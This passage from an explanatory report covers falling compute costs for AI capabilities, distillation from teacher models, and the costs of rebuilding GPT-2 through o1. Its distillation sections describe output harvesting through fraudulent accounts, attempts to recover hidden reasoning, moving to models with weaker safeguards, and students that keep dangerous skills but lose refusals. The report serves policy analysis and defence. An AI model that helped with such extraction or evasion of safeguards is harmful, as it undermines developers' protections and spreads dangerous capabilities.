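Most of this shared gain had arrived by the first half of 2024, and the estimate for late 2024 was no higher, so the yearly rate averages a jump and a plateau. The compute data are also limited, because most of the 809 models are variants that take their figure from one of 211 base models, and the figures for large closed models are outsiders' guesses. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use when they answer.

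Ho weighed these estimates in an essay for Epoch AI. His best guess was that better software, including post-training, cuts the compute a capability needs tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold, though he said the guess might change from day to day. If tenfold is right, software halves the cost 3.3 times a year, while hardware price-performance, growing at 49% a year, halves it 0.6 times. Hardware would then account for about 15% of the yearly fall in cost, half its share under the older image-classifier rate.

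Some similar estimates measure the price of using a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after subtracting hardware gains, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against using such a figure to confirm the threefold fall in training compute, because the two have different causes. Developers can lower the price of using a model by distilling a large model into a small one, even if training the large model costs as much as before.

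### Controlled training experiments

Researchers who train the models themselves can change one thing at a time, so they don't have to guess about compute. But those outside the leading companies can afford to train only small models.

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. They swapped out single components and measured how much compute each change saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. The separate gains over an LSTM multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements gained only a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the savings from many papers would therefore overstate progress, because the effects of some improvements overlap.

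In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, much less than the 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate savings.

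Patel and Han give several reasons why this estimate is lower than others. Some recipe changes help only in larger models, and they did not test synthetic data, new word-splitting methods or post-training. The results also depend on which collection represents each year. The Pile, a diverse collection of papers, code and legal texts, did worse than the 2019 Reddit links on their benchmarks.

If the compute a capability needs falls by a factor of r each year, it halves every 12 ÷ log₂(r) months. The halving times in the table come from this formula, except where a study gives its own.

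| Estimate | Data | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 8.4 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models on a combined benchmark scale | 6× (2× to 50×) | 4.6 months (12 to 2.1) |
| Scher for MIRI, median | Cheapest models per index level, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3 months |
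| Scher for MIRI, weighted mean | Same | 57× | 2.1 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | 6.7 months |
| Patel and Han | Training runs up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 methods | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Ho for Epoch AI, best guess | Judgement from the literature | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months (12 to 2.1) |

### Whether small developers gain as much as large ones

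The low figure from small experiments could mean that the other methods are wrong, or that software helps large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues think the second explanation is mostly right. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers at increasing sizes, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. Better division of compute contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and all other improvements together contribute 2.6.

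Together, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 11 months. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the two changes whose benefit grows with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that hardware makes in a decade if it doubles every two years.

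Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by sorting improvements into two kinds. Compute-independent improvements work at any scale, and three of them together reduced the compute needed 3.5-fold on a scaled-down GPT-2. Compute-dependent improvements hurt performance in the smallest models and caught up only as the models grew. They include the mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues think helps most above 10^23 FLOP. Josephson and his co-authors (2025) estimate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that perhaps 99% of all past gains were compute-dependent, though they classified many techniques from the literature without testing them at several scales.

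If this is right, the averages in the table overstate what a small actor gains. But the evidence from LSTMs comes from models trained with less than 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the line by five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slope make a large difference over that distance, and nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers.

The "small" training runs in these experiments also use much less compute than any actor capable of building a dangerous system could buy. At the speed assumed in the section on chip prices, a single H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds. A budget of $100,000 buys about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the level at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the 3,360-fold gain. An actor with that budget already gets most of the benefit of the Transformer, but would miss improvements that only help at 10^25 FLOP or more.

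The switch from LSTMs to Transformers cannot explain the recent fall in the compute needed to catch up either, because every model in the recent comparisons came after it. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, well below the largest budgets. Better data is a good candidate for what improved these small runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can take in almost any text. Anyone can download the best public collections of selected text.

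The pattern might also change if more developers had to work with limited compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because compute was growing so quickly. If compute were limited for a long time, they might look for methods that improve small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Josephson reports that Tom Davidson, who studies the speed of AI progress, objected that developers can also extrapolate from small experiments to find methods that work at scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

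A newcomer may be held back more by a lack of know-how than by a lack of scale. Mertens and colleagues attribute a factor of 7.5 in the 50-fold fall to shared techniques and the remaining factor of nearly 7 to techniques that belong to particular companies. They therefore expect capabilities to spread more slowly than many people assume.

They also report that when they include small developers, the compute needed for the same score falls close to 8,000-fold, though they do not publish the details. Their data for this score cover at most 26 months, so the fall is at least 60-fold a year, close to Scher's higher figure. It shows how little compute the best small models now need, but is little evidence of how many actors could train one.

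*The Closing Window* (2026) uses a range of threefold to 60-fold a year for software progress and warns that dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. For an actor that relies only on published methods, the 3.5-fold rate of shared progress is a more sensible starting point than the record-holders' rate. Such an actor can close part of the gap by training on the answers of a model built with the leaders' techniques, without having to discover those techniques itself.

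## How followers learn from models that already exist

In 2015, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues used the word distillation more narrowly than people do today. Followers can rarely use their method on a closed model.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer gathers queries, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. The developer then discards the poor outputs and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The student has usually been pre-trained, so it already writes fluently.

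A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 8% and all other tokens 2% between them. In Hinton's method, knowledge distillation, the student learns to match the whole distribution. If q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and p(w) is the student's, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

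**loss = −Σ q(w) × log p(w)**

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when p and q are the same. An ordinary sentence contains only the word "Canberra", while the full distribution also carries the information that Sydney is a better guess than Lisbon.

Customers of a closed model normally receive text without these probabilities. In that case q(w) is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, and the loss reduces to −log p(w) for that token. This is the objective of ordinary pre-training, with the teacher's text in place of web pages. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, says in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, 2026) that "synthetic data" describes today's practice better than "distillation" does.

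### What the teacher supplies

The simplest way to learn from an existing model is to train on its finished answers. Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 dataset for this purpose, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, according to *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book's course on post-training. That is about 190 tokens per prompt.

A student model can also learn from reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt. Traces are valuable training material because they may include false starts and checks that the final answer leaves out. The leading American developers therefore show customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the exact traces.

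In a third version, the teacher model prepares training material by rewriting messy text, inventing exercises or writing tests that check solutions. Lambert says most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind, in which a developer uses a lot of compute to get a small number of good training tokens.

The teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. The student doesn't need to see any of the teacher's own solutions.

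### Why learning from a teacher saves compute

In 2019, DistilBERT was an early demonstration of training a small model to imitate a larger one, Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, according to Epoch AI. BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute.

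The saving can be much larger for someone who already has a pre-trained model. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a 70-billion-parameter student for one pass through 10 billion tokens of reasoning traces, a set as big as OpenThoughts 3, takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. That costs about $5,800 at the illustrative rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training the same model on 10 trillion tokens would cost a thousand times as much, or $5.8 million. The traces are also cheap if the teacher model is inexpensive. In July 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model. At that price, 10 billion tokens cost $2,800.

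These sums leave out the cost of the people who choose the queries and filter the answers, and of any reinforcement learning that follows. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) describes training on a teacher's outputs as the start of a long process. Getting good prompts is often the hardest part of that process.

### What passes to the student

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that were common in their training data. The models had copied ChatGPT's style much better than its ability. The researchers concluded that closing the gap would take either a huge amount of imitation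 data or stronger base models.

The best open base models are far stronger than those of 2023, and followers also have much more training data. The OpenThoughts 3 dataset has about a thousand times as many tokens as Alpaca, most of them reasoning. *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, an article in the Swedish outlet Realtid summarising one in The Economist, reports a study in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. The model learned more than style, since it gave about three times as many correct answers, although one test cannot show how widely the gain extends.

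OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a more controlled comparison. OpenAI trained copies of the same pre-trained student on the teacher's work on coding and defensive security tasks. One group of students saw the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that ordinary users see. The other group saw the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI then tested the students on cybersecurity benchmarks.

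Student models trained on exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of tuning than those trained on summaries. After further reinforcement learning, they stayed ahead only at the largest compute budget for answering, and the students trained on summaries did better with less compute, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The result also suggests that a follower with enough compute for reinforcement learning can make up much of what it loses by seeing only summaries.

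A student model may pick up abilities that nobody meant to teach it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contained little about them. Anthropic thinks this happens because general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. The company makes the Claude models and wants to stop others copying them, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment.

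Safeguards do not transfer to the student model the way skills do. Filters and account checks run on the developer's own machines, so copying the model's skills does not copy them. The harvested answers also come mostly from requests the teacher fulfilled, so the student's training data contains few refusals.

Distillation works unevenly even when a developer has plenty of data. Lambert notes that some teacher models unexpectedly make the student model worse. Builders of open datasets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and smaller models often work better. He expects the largest gains when a developer enters a field without training data of its own, such as research-level physics.

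### The accusations against Chinese developers

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and had systematically harvested outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers and published much larger counts for some of them.

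| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
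| Xiaomi (MiMo) | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |

The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, four fifths of them from Alibaba. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day and supplied training data for three generations of Qwen models.

The number of exchanges overstates the number of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected, according to Anthropic. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. Some developers also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on their training systems.

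Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, based on request records, technical traces and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Outsiders cannot inspect most of this evidence. Anthropic also has a stake in the dispute, because it supports American controls on chip exports and argues that the copying makes those controls look less effective than they are.

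Several leading Chinese developers reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. They could reject it without denying any use of Claude's outputs, because a company could have collected millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's later accusations.

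### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Lambert examined the February numbers and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He considered this enough to improve post-training meaningfully, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens in the comparable stage of its training and could reasonably have used ten times as many. But he did not call distillation "a crucial factor" in the Chinese developers' capabilities.

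The September report weakens the part of Lambert's argument that rests on volume. DeepSeek's exchange count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its whole February total. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they came to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than a developer would normally use in that stage of training.

Lambert also thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because the best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into generating the student model's own attempts, which another model's outputs cannot replace. American companies spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024, according to Realtid. Lambert adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been used in training Moonshot's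 Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2, two strong Chinese models from the summer of 2026.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reaches a similar conclusion from the business side. It argues that some Chinese developers do not need distillation, and that losing it would be a temporary setback that hurt independent start-ups most. Large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have rich data of their own.

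Realtid reports a higher estimate of distillation's importance. It places Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones and says the gap might nearly double without distillation, which would mean distillation saves the followers up to about half a year. The estimate is a judgement, because nobody has a Chinese model trained without distillation to compare.

These views can be reconciled, because a developer can gain several months from a teacher model and still do most of the work itself, especially if the teacher supplies good examples in a field the developer has just entered. The evidence supports a real but partial contribution from teacher models, probably larger for start-ups short of chips than for Alibaba or ByteDance, even though Alibaba has the largest count. Lambert describes API access as a way to get more compute without the large financial commitment of buying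 a cluster.

### What the defences achieved in 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of cases.

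To defend against harvesting, Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that act together and tries to trace them to one organisation, so that it can act against all of them at once. Classifiers, smaller programs trained to recognise a pattern, block requests that look like harvesting. Customers see a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes poorer training data than the original. Users who show signs of abuse may have to verify their identity.

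OpenAI tested its defences with automated attackers that adapted to each model's responses. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new safeguards. The success rate for recovering reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

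Both companies measured their own work. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises, and OpenAI tested only the attacks it thought to try. Realtid reports that Anthropic does not necessarily expect the effect to last, but Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with the tighter restrictions, which would suggest that they work in practice.

When one company defends its models well, harvesting can also shift to another company. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Fable because its safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees judged to be weaker. In February Lambert thought stopping distillation entirely was almost impossible while companies sold API access to their best models. Judging by the October figures, companies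 seem able to make it much less productive without closing the API.

### Savings that need no access to the teacher

A follower also saves by knowing that a result is possible, whereas the leader had to try methods that failed. By Cottier and colleagues' estimate of development compute, a follower that knew the right recipe in advance could avoid between a sixth and three quarters of the total. Real followers know less, but OpenAI's o1 showed that long reasoning before an answer improves results, and DeepSeek seemed to catch up with it within months while using less training compute, as Epoch AI notes.

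Followers can learn a leader's methods from its publications. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules for predicting how performance grows with compute) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute. Other developers then replicated them. Leaders now publish less, but most of the top Chinese developers release their best models for anyone to download, so leaders also learn from followers.

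When employees change jobs, they take with them methods that no paper describes. Some of the techniques that Mertens and colleagues found to be specific to one company may eventually spread this way. But movement between the United States and China does not clearly favour the followers. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing share now stay to work there.

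Followers can also buy training material after its price has fallen. Much reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic checks, such as a broken program that the model must repair. Lambert (*Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, 2026) reports that a few leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, which followers, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. He thinks people have overlooked how much this matters because they have focused on distillation.

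Starting from an open-weight model saves the most money. In the worked example above, it removes the $5.8 million and leaves less than $10,000 for the traces and the tuning. An open-weight model can also serve as the teacher. According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model itself, then began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Sequoia notes that this was legal, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models' outputs this way. If Anthropic's accusations are right, part of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have come from Claude.

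### The leader's spending comes first

All these savings depend on someone else's earlier spending, so a follower's costs can be far lower than the cost of reaching the capability first. Catch-up rates also depend on leaders continuing to produce stronger models and sell access to them, and would probably fall if the leaders stopped.

When a leader keeps a model private, followers cannot train on its outputs. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use. Followers would still learn that such a model exists and roughly what it can do. If general reasoning carries over to dangerous tasks, as Anthropic's research suggests, they could also gain some of its dangerous capabilities by training on the outputs of a weaker, commercially available model.

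When a capable teacher model has open weights, nobody can limit how often others query it. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from. Defences around closed models would then protect only the abilities that open-weight models still lack.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has warned that distillation can bring a company close to the frontier but not necessarily past it, Realtid reports. Lambert thinks a student model can occasionally overtake its teacher. His example is a Claude Sonnet model that for a time outperformed the larger Opus line, which he believes had helped to train it. Anthropic had plenty of its own compute to improve Sonnet, and a follower would also need compute to improve its model beyond its teacher's level.

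## What it costs to rebuild the frontier models of earlier years

Several developers have rebuilt a famous model and published the cost, which shows how much followers save in practice. The best-known rebuilds match OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and o1 (2024), the first reasoning model. A rebuild can look cheaper than it is if it matches the original on one benchmark but falls short on others, or if its published cost covers only the final training run while the original's covers more.

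### GPT-2

The cost of rebuilding GPT-2 is the best documented because enthusiasts compete to rebuild it. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that the run cost about $43,000, at $8 an hour for each chip (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Willison (2026)). He believes the model read about 100 billion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, then gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP. The true amount of compute could be three times higher or lower, because OpenAI said little about the training.

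In July 2024 Karpathy rebuilt GPT-2 with llm.c, a training program he had written. He rented one server with eight H100 GPUs for 24 hours at $28 an hour, for a total of $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*).

That is 64 times cheaper in five and a half years. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware, 3 to fewer FLOP, and the rest, a little over 2, to software that uses the chips more fully. The hardware factor is probably too high, because it compares the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers with the TPU's speed on 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, a dollar bought about 5.4 times as much arithmetic in 2024 as in 2019. Better use of the chips would then have to account for a factor of about 3.5. This is plausible, because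 the token counts above imply that OpenAI's chips ran at about 11% of their peak speed and Karpathy's at about 39%.

Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens because he had better text and trained on it only once, while OpenAI probably made about ten passes through a smaller collection. His text came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection that the company Hugging Face built by having an open-weight model grade web pages for educational value, so even this rebuild of a 2019 model depended on a much later one. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* argues that OpenAI could have saved much of the compute in 2019 if it had collected more text of the same quality and known how much a model of that size needed.

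The 2024 rebuild matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. The rebuild's training data, FineWeb-Edu, may happen to suit that test, so the match is weak evidence of how the two models compare on other tasks. Karpathy later switched to CORE, a broader measure that combines 22 evaluations, on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

Karpathy's next project, nanochat, covers the whole process from raw text to a working chatbot. According to Willison (2025), training a model slightly better than GPT-2 in October 2025 took 12 hours on an eight-H100 server at about $24 an hour, or about $288 in total. By the end of January 2026, training took 3.04 hours and cost about $73, and the model had a CORE score of 0.2585. Karpathy calculated that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, and thought this was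 an underestimate. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he attributes the fall to better chips, software, algorithms and data.

The record kept falling, from 2.76 hours in early February to 2.02 hours on 4 March, according to the leaderboard on nanochat's project page. That 27% saving came from switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset. On 14 March the record reached 1.65 hours, according to a summary by RepoPilot, a site that describes software projects. At $24 an hour, that is about $40. The last improvements came from "autoresearch", in which an AI agent proposes changes to the training program and tests them.

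None of these prices includes the experiments needed to work out the training recipe. According to the software company Apidog, nanochat's developers did dozens of training runs to learn how a model's settings should change with its size. A newcomer who downloads nanochat gets the benefit of that work for $40, but working out the recipe cost far more.

### The speedruns

A separate competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, shows where such savings come from. Contestants compete to train a smaller GPT-2-style model, with 124 million parameters, to a set accuracy at predicting a fixed sample of web text in the shortest time. They all use eight H100s and the same training data. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. At $24 an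 hour for the server, the cost of a run fell from $18 to 57 cents.

That is about 6.5-fold a year, much faster than the long-run trend for GPT-2, but contestants spent the first months catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, the Muon optimiser, which decides how far to shift each parameter during training. The developers of large models such as Kimi K2 later adopted it. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 of the improvement to techniques copied directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adapted techniques and only 1.6 to inventions. The record had already fallen to 3 minutes in January 2025 and stayed there until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

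Contestants look for anything that works at this one size, so some of their tricks will fail on larger models. METR notes that the record includes only the ideas that succeeded. Even though every winning program is public, estimates of the total gain since 2019 differ widely. Parker Whitfill puts the speed-up on fixed hardware at 707-fold, while Hans Gundlach puts the fall in cost at about 75-fold. Their estimates of the yearly fall in FLOP are closer, both at about 1.6- to 1.7-fold. Neither rate includes gains from better training text. With those gains included, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a yearly fall of about 2.2-fold.

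METR counts four records that credit an AI agent alongside a human, all fairly shallow improvements. One agent noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. In June 2026, a post on the link site Backlist (2026) claimed that an automated research system had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its final training run took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the illustrative rent of $2 an hour, the same computation would cost about $440,000 today, compared with at least $4.6 million in 2020. In 2022, Mosaic offered a price close to $440,000 by training a smaller model on more text, as the Chinchilla study recommended. Mosaic sold training services, so it had an incentive to advertise a low figure.

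OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho uses this difference to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score fell two- to fivefold a year.

If that rate held for all five years, reaching GPT-3's MMLU score in 2025 would have taken between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, or $140 to $14,000 of computing. The lower end is hard to believe, because it is only about five times the compute of nanochat's record run, which produced a model at GPT-2's level. MMLU also favours the newer model, because benchmark tuning and leaked test questions were probably rarer in 2020. A test of how naturally a model continues a story might show a smaller gain.

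### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the most quoted rebuild. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek priced these at $2 each and published a cost of about $5.6 million.

V3 matches or exceeds GPT-4 on many text benchmarks. On MMLU, DeepSeek reports 88.5% for V3, and OpenAI reports 86.4% for the original GPT-4. Unlike GPT-4, however, V3 cannot interpret images.

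At rental prices, V3's training run cost $5.6 million, while GPT-4's would have cost about $80 million 21 months earlier, by Cottier and colleagues' rule of thumb. That is a 14-fold fall, or about 4.6-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues' $40 million figure for GPT-4 would make the fall only sevenfold, but it is an amortised cost and so isn't comparable with V3's rental price. The FLOP used in training fell more slowly than the cost. V3 activates 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

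V3's closest contemporary was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. According to Josephson, its final run took 30.84 million hours on H100s, which are better chips than V3's, or about $62 million at the same $2 an hour. Software did not improve enough in five months to explain the 11-fold difference in cost. Meta had plenty of chips and chose a simple, expensive design, while DeepSeek had few and engineered around the shortage, which supports Shah's warning about measuring progress from wasteful models.

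DeepSeek's technical report says that the $5.6 million covers only V3's official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented its chips by the hour, although the company owned its cluster.

Cottier and colleagues' ratios give a rough estimate of the missing costs. If development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, DeepSeek needed $7 million to $22 million of computing. If computing made up 47–64% of the total, development cost between $10 million and $48 million. The ratios come from Western companies, so the estimate may be too high for a Chinese company with lower salaries.

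DeepSeek also needed the 2,048 H800 chips that V3 trained on for about two months. At the H100's 2023 price, that many chips would cost about $61 million, and the rest of the servers and the network would bring the total to well over $100 million. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total server cost at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the published figure. That estimate covers all of the company's servers, which also run experiments, train other models and answer customers' requests.

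The cost depends on who is rebuilding the model. A developer that already has a cluster and a team, and follows DeepSeek's published design, would spend close to the rental price of the computing time. At the October 2026 H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, that is $7.6 million, more than DeepSeek's figure of two years earlier. A well-funded newcomer with a competent team can expect to spend tens of millions of dollars, and one that cannot rent needs more than $100 million for hardware.

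### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and has never published its compute or cost. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, in January 2025. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. At $2 per H800 hour, that is 147,000 hours, or about 12 days on the 512 chips DeepSeek used.

The sum covers only the work of turning an existing model, V3, into the reasoning model R1. The two training runs together cost about $5.9 million. That total excludes the preparatory experiments on smaller models and, if OpenAI's accusation is right, anything R1 may have learned from OpenAI's models.

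In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1 on competition mathematics and scored about four percentage points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what o1 cost to train, so outsiders can't tell how far the cost fell.

The table lists the rebuilds. Each yearly rate is the total fall in cost spread evenly over the time between the original and the rebuild, except for gpt-oss-20b, whose rate is Ho's estimate for compute alone.

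| Original, with cost of final run | Rebuild | Hardware and time | Cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019): 9 × 10^20 FLOP, $43,000 | llm.c, July 2024 | 8 H100s, 24 hours | $672 | 2.2× |
| GPT-2 | nanochat, October 2025 | 8 H100s, 12 hours | $288 | 2.1× |
| GPT-2 | nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100s, 3.04 hours | $73 | 2.5× |
| GPT-2 | nanochat, March 2026 | 8 H100s, 1.65 hours | about $40 | 2.7× |
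| GPT-3 (2020): 3 × 10^23 FLOP, at least $4.6 million | Mosaic, 2022 | unknown | about $460,000 | about 3× |
| GPT-3 | gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | about GPT-3's FLOP, much higher MMLU score | unpublished | 2× to 5× |
| GPT-4 (2023): 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about $80 million at rental prices | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2.788 million H800 hours | $5.6 million | 4.6× |
| o1 (2024): unpublished | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | V3 plus 147,000 H800 hours | $5.9 million including V3 | unknown |

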